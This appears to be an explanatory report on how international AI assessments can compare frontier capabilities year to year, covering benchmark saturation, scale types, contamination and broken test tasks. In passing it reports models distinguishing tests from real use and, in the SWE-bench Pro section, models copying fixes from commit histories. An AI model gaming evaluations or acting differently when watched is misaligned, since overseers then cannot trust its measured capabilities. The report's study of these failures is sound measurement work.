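# Tracking frontier AI capabilities from year to year in an international assessment

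## What an international assessment must be able to compare from year to year

International assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are reports in which scientists from many countries summarise, for governments, what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. A government comparing this year's edition with last year's will want to know how much more the best systems can do, and whether they improved faster or slower than in the year before. The assessments published so far are a fair guide to how much the systems have improved but a poor guide to whether the pace has changed, because the tests differ from edition to edition and few stay useful for long.

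### Who writes the assessments, and how often

The oldest of these series is the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it, and the UK government, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead it (UK government, 2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025.

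In the foreword to the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that the field moves too quickly for one yearly publication, with significant changes in months and sometimes weeks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *First key update* (2025), dates that shorter report to 15 October 2025 and lists it as the first of two. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. Its advisory panel had one member nominated by each of 29 nations, the United Nations (UN), the OECD and the European Union. Over 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The UK has agreed to run the secretariat only until the participating countries find a permanent host for the report, so it is still undecided who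 will maintain the series and its data in the long run.

The UN now has its own series. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first output, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July 2026. In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027, after which the panel is to report annually, with thematic briefs in between.

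In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gives its first public account of the tests it has run on more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence at a given date.) The two international bodies mostly review and synthesise what others have measured, while the institute builds and runs its own tasks.

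### Which charts recur

Most capability charts use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) plot the scores of leading systems on four benchmarks from April 2023 to November 2025: SWE-bench Verified for programming, MATH and FrontierMath for mathematics, and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science questions. They also chart training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI agents can complete at a stated success rate.

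Five months later, the UN panel plotted GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath again, left out the other two benchmarks, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard for general-purpose models. It also included a time horizon chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines roughly 40 benchmarks into a single score. It showed large technology companies' infrastructure spending instead of training compute.

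| Measure | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Can a reader lay one chart beside the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes, but scores are now close to the ceiling |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Yes, Tiers 1–3 | Only after checking that the problems are the same |
| SWE-bench Verified, MATH | Yes | No | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | Yes | No |
| Time horizon | Yes, at 80% success | Yes, with no success rate in the caption | Not as printed |
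| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Yes | No, company investment instead | No |

The UN report is not a successor to the Safety Report and need not use the same charts. But a ministry will have both, and the time horizon row shows how easily comparing them could mislead. The Safety Report charts the horizon at 80% success, which was roughly half an hour in 2025. The axis of the UN chart runs to four hours. Elsewhere, the Safety Report puts the horizon at 50% success at about 2.5 hours, so the UN panel most likely plotted the 50% series. Anyone who compared the two charts directly would see the horizon rise from half an hour to several hours in five months, and a factor of about five or six in that rise would come from the lower success threshold alone.

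FrontierMath scores need similar care. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems scored under 2% on the full set when the benchmark came out in 2024 and that OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached about 25%. The United Nations panel gives 19% for January 2025 and 88% for 2026. Much of that rise is surely real, but how much of it a government can attribute to one year depends on whether "the full set" and "Tiers 1–3" are the same problems and whether the testers worked under the same conditions.

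The 2026 edition of the Safety Report lists developments since January 2025, but it gives both a current and an earlier value for only one capability. AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. These values are comparable because one research group used the same method to test the models of both years. Benchmark results are harder to compare between the two full editions. TechRepublic highlighted the 2025 edition's results for OpenAI's o3 model in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. The 2026 benchmark chart includes programming and science but not abstract reasoning.

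The two international assessments also share sources. Both rely on Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, for their benchmark charts, and on METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, for their time horizons. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation, and a change of method at either source would affect both assessments. The UK institute's figures are more independent, although it used METR's method for its own chart of task length.

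### Level, pace and the scale of the measure

The level of capability is what the best models can do at a given date, and the rate is how quickly that level changes. Detecting a change in the rate requires at least two rates, and therefore at least three levels measured on the same scale. The Safety Report has had two full editions, which provide two levels and one rate. For now, any claim in it about acceleration has to come from charts that cover several years, not from comparing editions.

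Even on a time-horizon chart, whether progress appears to have sped up depends on how the analyst fits the trend. Bengio and colleagues describe a time horizon that has grown exponentially at a steady rate, doubling roughly every seven months for six years. The United Nations panel splits the same kind of series at October 2024 and finds a doubling time of 6.6 months before that date and 4.6 months after it. These findings are compatible because the first is an average over the whole period and the second allows the growth rate to change. But a minister who read only the first would conclude that the pace had held steady, while one who read only the second would conclude that it had increased by almost half.

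Rates are also far more sensitive to error than levels. Suppose that each year's reading of the time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. In the worst case, where the two errors go in opposite directions, a true tripling over twelve months (a doubling time of 7.6 months) could look like growth by only a third (29 months) or by a factor of 6.75 (4.4 months). An error that both years share, however, does not affect the growth rate. If the testers overestimate by half how long people need for every task, both horizons come out too long by the same factor and the ratio between them is still right. A somewhat inaccurate measure is therefore acceptable in a series, provided that it stays the same between readings.

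How much a reader may conclude also depends on the type of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives rank order only. The UK institute sorts its cyber tasks into difficulty levels, and an expert-level task ranks above an apprentice-level one, but nobody can tell from this by how much.
- An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero, like temperature in degrees Celsius. The ECI is meant to work this way, so a rise of 10 points should mean as much at the bottom as at the top, while a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times the capability of 100.
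- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. A model with twice the training compute of another took exactly twice as many operations to train.

An ordinal measure is enough to show that this year's best model beats last year's. Showing whether progress has sped up requires at least an interval scale, because it involves comparing the sizes of improvements. The United Nations panel makes such a comparison when it reports that the ECI frontier rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. These figures show that progress nearly doubled in speed only if a point represents the same improvement in capability anywhere on the index.

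Benchmark percentages are difficult to compare from year to year. A percentage is a ratio scale for counting right answers, but it is closer to an ordinal scale for measuring capability, because the last questions a model fails are usually harder than the first ones it got right. According to the UN panel, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, a gain of about 59 points. It can rise only about 5 points further, so a chart of that benchmark will show progress nearly stopping, however much the models improve.

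### What a good series has to withstand

An international assessment could use training compute, task length, combined indices or expert judgement to compare AI capabilities from one edition to the next. Seven practical tests distinguish measures that can support this comparison for several years from those that only look good in a single edition.

The measure must be hard enough that even the best model scores well below the maximum. According to the United Nations panel, models score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which then cannot be used to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. It is hard to predict how long a benchmark will remain difficult enough. The Safety Report cites a survey in which experts saw an even chance that models would reach 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. The UN panel reports a score of 88% in 2026, though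 possibly on a somewhat different selection of problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top score was still only 45%, but that was up from 8% just 16 months earlier.

A score must also mean the same thing in both years. Models now improve after their release because users can give them more computing power to work through a problem. Results also depend on the software around a model (its tools, prompts and budget). When the UK AI Security Institute improved that software for one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. If the institute had made that change between two editions without mentioning it, readers would have mistaken the gain for progress in AI.

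The assessment also needs a unit that a minister can understand. Hours of skilled human work need little explanation, and neither does the institute's description of some tasks as typically requiring more than ten years of professional experience. Index points and FLOP need a good deal. Percentages seem plain but are easy to misread. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. This requirement is in some tension with the previous ones, because the units that are easiest to understand often rest on rough estimates of how long people take or how much experience they would need.

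Every value should be reported with its uncertainty. The UK institute normally runs each task ten times per model and prints error bars where it can. These show random variation between runs, but not whether the tasks are a fair sample of the skill being measured, which is usually the larger concern. The institute's trend charts also follow the best result so far, which is a common choice. Such a line can never fall, and when scores are noisy it drifts upward simply because the institute has tested more models.

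An assessment must resist gaming by both developers and models. Developers have commercial reasons to do well on prominent tests, and the models' training data may contain the answers. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could lead an assessment to understate what they can do. Keeping the questions private helps, but it limits outside checking. The UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check those parts of its series.

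An international assessment has to cover models from more than one country. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. A measure that depends on developers' cooperation will tend to leave some of these out, and the gap between the leading countries is among the things governments most want to follow. The assessment also has to cover more than one language. The Safety Report cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A frontier series in English may be consistent from year to year without showing how well the technology works for people in Addis Ababa.

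Finally, the measure needs funding every year, including years when nothing dramatic happens. Realistic test environments cost much more to build than a quiz, and the United Nations panel finds that few organisations have invested enough in them. They are also expensive to run. For one comparison of agent software, the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks on tuning alone, then ran each version 10 or 15 times with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per run. For its biology and chemistry scores, it needed people with doctorates or equivalent experience to answer the same questions, and it checked some of the laboratory protocols that models wrote in a real laboratory. An assessment that commissions such work has to budget for repeating it on old models as well as new ones, though developers do not keep old models available indefinitely.

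## How benchmarks saturate, and how fast

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, because their scores are all near its ceiling. GPQA Diamond is close to that point three years after its release. Any fixed test will eventually saturate if models keep improving on it. It is harder to predict how soon, and this matters for an annual report because the tests chosen for one edition must still work in the next.

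### Why scores flatten near the top

The questions in a benchmark vary in difficulty. A weak model gets only the easiest ones right. As models improve, they work through the large group of middling questions and scores climb fast, until only the hardest remain. Plotted against ability, the score traces an S, which statisticians usually describe with a logistic curve:

score = c / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

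Here x is the model's ability, d is the ability at which a model gets half the available marks, a is the steepness of the curve, and c is the highest score a model can reach. If the questions are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a small range of ability.

On such a curve, equal gains in ability produce unequal gains in score. With c at 100%, an improvement that takes one model from 50% to 60% would take another from 95% to only 96.6%, and a third from 5% to 7.3%. Scores therefore understate progress when a benchmark is new and very hard, and again when it is old and nearly saturated.

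Data from Epoch AI show how badly saturation can distort a judgement about the pace of progress. The table gives three OpenAI models' scores on a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics contest for school students) and on FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder.

| Model | Released | Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 6% | 0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | 9% |
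| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 87% | 25% |

Models' gains on the mock AIME slowed from about 15 points a month to about 2, while the same models gained about 2 points a month on FrontierMath in both periods. Looking only at the mock AIME would therefore suggest that progress had collapsed. The constant FrontierMath gains don't prove that progress was steady, though, because scores were still on the slow lower part of that benchmark's curve.

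The width of the S-curve also gives a rough idea of how long a test stays informative. On the mock AIME, scores rose from 6% (GPT-4o) to 87% (GPT-5 mini) over about 15 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The United Nations panel put the frontier's recent growth at 15.3 points a year, so such a test is informative for about a year. This estimate is a little circular, since Epoch fits the index partly to these same scores, but it explains why tests have such short lifetimes. The best models now cross the typical test's range of difficulty in a year or two.

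Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key lower its ceiling, the score a model would get by solving every problem correctly. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, the ceiling is about 95%, and a model at 93% has 2 points left to gain instead of 7. Few benchmarks come with a good estimate of their ceiling. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks, with the highest rate for the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. That rate is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score of 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, as recorded by Epoch. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", so the 42% is more likely the share of bad questions among the 50 that a statistical filter ranked as most suspect, and it should not be read as a ceiling of 58%.

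### A way to measure saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, provides a definition and a formula for benchmark saturation, which researchers had until recently judged by appearance. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well short of that level, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better kind of model may yet pull ahead. The definition does not refer to human performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another.

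The saturation index compares the spread of the top five scores with the noise in them:

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of questions, n, with an effective number, n^0.5. A test of 500 questions counts as one of about 22.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5].
4. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
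5. The index is S = exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the top model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. The standard error is about 0.074, R is 0.41 and the index S is about 0.85, which falls in the range Akhtar and colleagues class as high (0.7 to 0.9). If the two scores were 70% and 40%, R would be 2.1 and S about 0.01, at the bottom of the low class. Among the real benchmarks they studied, MATH-500 had an index of 0.92, with the top five models all scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five were spread over 11.4 points, had an index of 0.22.

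The square root in step 2 strongly affects these results. The paper introduces it because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. But it makes the noise look much bigger than it is. In the 95% and 92% example, the index falls from 0.85 to 0.02 if all 500 questions are counted, and rises to 0.99 if the number of questions is ignored. There is no obviously correct value for the parameter that sets how much the number of questions counts.

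Akhtar and colleagues report the same sensitivity across their whole sample. Only 18% of benchmarks kept their original class (out of five) when they counted every question, and 48% did when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. An assessment could reasonably use the index to decide which tests to replace first, but it should not rely heavily on the label "high".

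The saturation labels can also conflict with the paper's own significance test, which treats top models as similar when R is below 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam is labelled as having low saturation, although its R of 1.23 means its top five models count as similar. If all 2,500 questions were counted, the gap between them would be nearly nine standard errors, which is clearly significant.

A more basic limitation is that the formula measures only the first half of the definition, how tightly the top models cluster, and not whether they are near the ceiling. LiveBench, a test that its makers refresh regularly, gets 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves interpret this as stagnation. A new test that every model fails would also get an index near 1, so anyone using the index still has to check the scores.

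### What predicts saturation

To find out which benchmarks remain useful, Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from highly cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added some to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final set had 60 benchmarks, from one month to nine and a half years old. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as who wrote the questions, whether the answers are public and how many languages the test covers.

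Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. In a joint statistical model, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more saturated and larger ones less so. Part of the size effect comes from the index itself, which uses the number of questions as an input. On a test of 10,000 questions, top scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.48 instead of 0.85. The advice to build larger tests is sound because they measure small differences more precisely, but the correlation adds little evidence for it.

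The effect of age is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. On its own, that trend is not statistically significant. Apparently 45% of the oldest group remained unsaturated, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that nearly every benchmark saturates within a few years. Part of the explanation may be that testers stop running old benchmarks on new models. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards are out of date. A benchmark with well-spread scores in 2023 will still look unsaturated if nobody has updated its leaderboard since.

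Several supposed safeguards made no detectable difference:

- **Private questions.** Private and public tests had similar levels of saturation, and the paper advises designers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce such a result about 6% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit. Keeping questions private may still help.
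- **Written answers instead of multiple choice.** With 31 benchmarks of one kind and 28 of the other, of similar ages, this is a fairer comparison. It showed no meaningful difference.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual tests looked less saturated, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49 for English-only ones.

Having experts write the questions may slow saturation. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, so this evidence is only suggestive. One of the paper's two examples is also out of date. The paper lists ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, as unsaturated despite long exposure. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past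 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, their conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) now present the first version as a case of stagnation that ended when a new kind of model appeared. A benchmark can therefore stay unsaturated for years and then saturate quickly, so how long it has lasted is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

### How long recent tests have lasted

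Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to stay challenging for years are saturating within months. Recent tests give some support to both claims.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen fastest. The benchmark is a set of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people solved with no preparation. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported subsequent scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness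 (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

Some of that speed comes from the scoring rule. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a skilled first-time player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%, one that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that matches the person gets 100%. A model can therefore climb most of the scale by using fewer actions on levels it could already finish, so the rise from below 1% to above 60% does not represent a hundredfold gain in ability.

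Humanity's Last Exam has proved more durable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company's figures, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *全球最强 AI 模型*, put the model at 74.2%, against 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The United Nations panel reported 45% in mid-2026, but some of the increase may come from test conditions, since models usually do better on such questions when they can search the web.

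| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Latest best score found | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% (late 2024) | 88% (by July 2026) | Under 20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | About 21 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits (March 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) | 5 |

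FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 fall in the faster half of Epoch's range, although the FrontierMath scores may not all refer to the same set of problems. ARC-AGI-3 is either exhausted after five months, which would put it outside the range, or still has more than a third of its scale left. Humanity's Last Exam is nearly two years old but still easily separates two leading models, whose scores differ by 17 points, far more than the sampling error on 2,500 questions.

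Older tests lasted longer. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and needed almost seven years to reach 97.5%. MATH came out in March 2021 with a best score of 6.9% and took about four years to approach its ceiling. Benchmark lifetimes are probably shrinking, since faster progress at the frontier covers the same range of difficulty in less time. But these are famous benchmarks, not a random sample, and the start date is somewhat arbitrary. A test released years before any model can make headway on it will appear to last a long time, even though scores stay near zero for most of that period. Measuring lifetimes properly would require following a fixed group of benchmarks from release and testing new models on all of them.

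### What this does to a yearly report

A benchmark is useful to an international assessment only for the time it has left after being adopted. Suppose the writers choose a benchmark when it is six months old, publish three months later, and release a new edition every year. If the benchmark lasts one year in total, it has three months left at publication and will be useless in the next edition. If it lasts two years, it can be used in one more edition, and if it lasts three, in two more. Showing a change of pace requires three yearly readings, so only a benchmark at the upper end of Epoch's range would last long enough.

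In February 2026, the last Safety Report still charted MATH, although the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data were already within one percentage point of one another on the 500-question version. The line for MATH was accurate but could not have shown any further improvement.

A benchmark can also go from unsolved to saturated between two editions. An assessment that recorded ARC-AGI-3 scores each March would have 0.37% for 2026 and, quite possibly, a figure close to 100% for 2027. Those two scores would not show whether the models had improved steadily or all at once. Scores for the months in between exist only because ARC Prize tested new models as they came out. Writers who want to track the pace of improvement need those dated scores, even if they publish once a year.

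Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test, and that they report the spread among the top systems alongside the best score. Both practices would suit an assessment. A rule such as "replace the test once the top five systems score near the ceiling and within the margin of error of one another" is easier to defend if the assessment's writers adopted it before they saw the results. Akhtar and Reuel add that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance are especially vulnerable, because officials often cannot update them as fast as the tests become outdated.

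A test retired from the frontier chart can still show how quickly cheap and freely available models catch up, which many governments care about as much as the frontier itself. GPT-4 had nearly saturated GSM8K by March 2023. Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone could download, scored 54% on it that September, and the similarly small Llama 3.1-8B reached 82% the following July.

### A solved task or a worn-out instrument

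Scores at a test's ceiling sometimes, but not always, mean that AI can now do what the test was about. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself, and that convergence near the top is good evidence of mastery if the test is a valid measure of a clearly defined skill. In other cases the scores are no longer informative, for example because the models have adapted to one format or because the test never covered the harder parts of the skill. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on tests with known flaws, where it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

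The best way to tell these cases apart is to give the same models new tasks that require the same skill. Some evidence of this kind exists for ARC-AGI-3, but it is mixed. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead in July to better logical reasoning. The Decoder compared that explanation with results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models, and its advantage over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

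Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test cannot identify what Anthropic trained on. His explanation is plausible because Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but better reasoning may also have contributed. Witness is one person's benchmark, and the smaller gain on its different scale could partly reflect where each test sits on its own S-curve. Opus 5 probably did improve at this kind of task, but by less than the rise from Opus 4.8's 1.5% to Opus 5's 30.2% suggests.

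GPT-6 Astra's result in September is stronger evidence of a solved task. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games that ARC Prize had not published. The claim that AI can match people at these particular games now looks well supported, at least with the more generous harness, and an assessment should report it as a finding. The next edition will also need another test, because the score for each level is capped at 100%, which leaves almost no room under that harness for ARC-AGI-3 to measure whether Astra's successor is better.

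## Contamination, faulty questions and test conditions

A benchmark that is far from saturated can still mislead readers about progress. Its scores may rise without the model itself becoming more capable if the answers have leaked into training data, someone has corrected faulty questions, or the testers have given the model better software to work with.

### How a leak can look like progress

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. A simple formula shows what it does to a score:

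observed score = c + (1 − c)p

Here c is the share of questions that have leaked, all of which the model answers correctly, and p is the share it would answer correctly if none had leaked. If p is 50% and no questions leak, the score is 50%. If a fifth leak, the score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, although the model is no more capable.

A leak can also make the pace of progress appear to change. Suppose true ability is 30%, 40% and 50% in three successive years, and a fifth of the questions leak before the third test and are all answered correctly. The scores will be 30%, 40% and 60%, and progress will seem to have doubled in speed. Weak models gain most from a leak, so new and very hard tests are the most exposed. The same leak lifts a model from 5% to 24%, but another from 90% to only 92%. If the same share c of the questions is leaked every year, progress looks slower than it is, because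 each measured gain is only 1 − c times the real one.

Real models sometimes fail questions they have seen, so c is best understood as an effective share. Outsiders rarely know the value of c, so they cannot simply subtract the leak's effect from a published score.

### How to look for a leak

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for long strings of words from the test. This requires access that developers rarely give, and it misses paraphrases, translations and discussions of the answers.

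Another method is to write a new test with questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test, GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, reports results on two versions of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because models might have read about the vulnerabilities in the original version, OpenAI built a second one from those of the previous three months. On the newer version, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The drop is a good reason to distrust the 100%, but it would measure the effect of a leak only if both versions were equally hard, and recent vulnerabilities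 may well be harder to exploit.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Annual mathematics contests suit this method because their organisers check that the problems are new. The comparison is misleading if the later problems are harder, or if the developer continued training the model on material published after the stated cutoff.

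FrontierMath allows a similar comparison, based on OpenAI's access to the problems instead of dates. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, its hardest part. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI cannot see. A leak would tend to produce a higher score on the problems OpenAI can see. But the hidden problems may have been easier, which could have masked a small leak.

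Finally, testers can ask a model to reproduce the questions or answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's fix, with the correct line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

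Such recall proves exposure, but not that exposure raised the score. In OpenAI's example from Claude Opus 4.5, the model recited lines that the project's maintainers had deleted in their fix, which any model taking the test can read in the code it receives. Failure to recite a question does not show that the score is unaffected, because training on the question can help a model that cannot repeat it word for word. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model recognised, so its experiment provides no estimate of c.

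Better evidence of contamination comes from tasks that a model is very unlikely to pass without prior information about the solution. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

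Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain all 31 passes, and earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks. Even so, a leak of this size could account for all the apparent progress in those six months.

### Broken tasks in two programming tests

Faulty questions reduce the highest possible score on a test, and usually reduce lower scores too. If a test marks correct answers wrong on a share f of its tasks, a model that correctly solves a share p of the tasks scores about (1 − f)p.

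OpenAI looked for such faults in the 138 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material defects in 82 tasks (59.4%). The tests for 49 of these required details, such as a particular function name, that were missing from the task description. The tests for another 26 checked for features that were missing from the description, and the other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

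OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models fail, which are more likely to be broken, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 broken tasks mean that at least 16.4% of all 500 are broken, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. A model working honestly could therefore score at most about 84%, close to the best score at the time. An audit of failures is also poorly suited to finding tests so lax that they accept wrong answers.

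OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the newer test's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers working separately, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of all the public tasks, though they leave out any defects the filter missed.

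Some defects raise scores. The engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete fixes pass, for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Excluding these, both reviews found that 23% to 25% of tasks had faults that could make a correct solution fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who independently audited the entire set, gives a similar range of 15% to 24% for unsolvable tasks.

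An honest solver should therefore reach about 75% to 77% on SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI reports that frontier models had already reached 80.3%. Models may have guessed some of the unstated requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (their records of past changes), and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for that reason.

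Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs, according to a company blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model lost only about a sixth of its successes, so it could have solved most of the tasks without copying.

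Copying of this kind would not explain most of the trend either. OpenAI reported that frontier models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. Even if copying added 14 points to the later score and nothing to the earlier one, 43 points of improvement would remain.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Errors in a very hard test can go unnoticed for a long time. Mathematicians who gave a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second review for Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

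The human reviewers were specialists, but they still missed most of the errors. Checking such problems properly may take about as much skill as solving them. If so, the faults in today's hardest tests will be found only when models can nearly solve the problems. Corrections on this scale could happen regularly.

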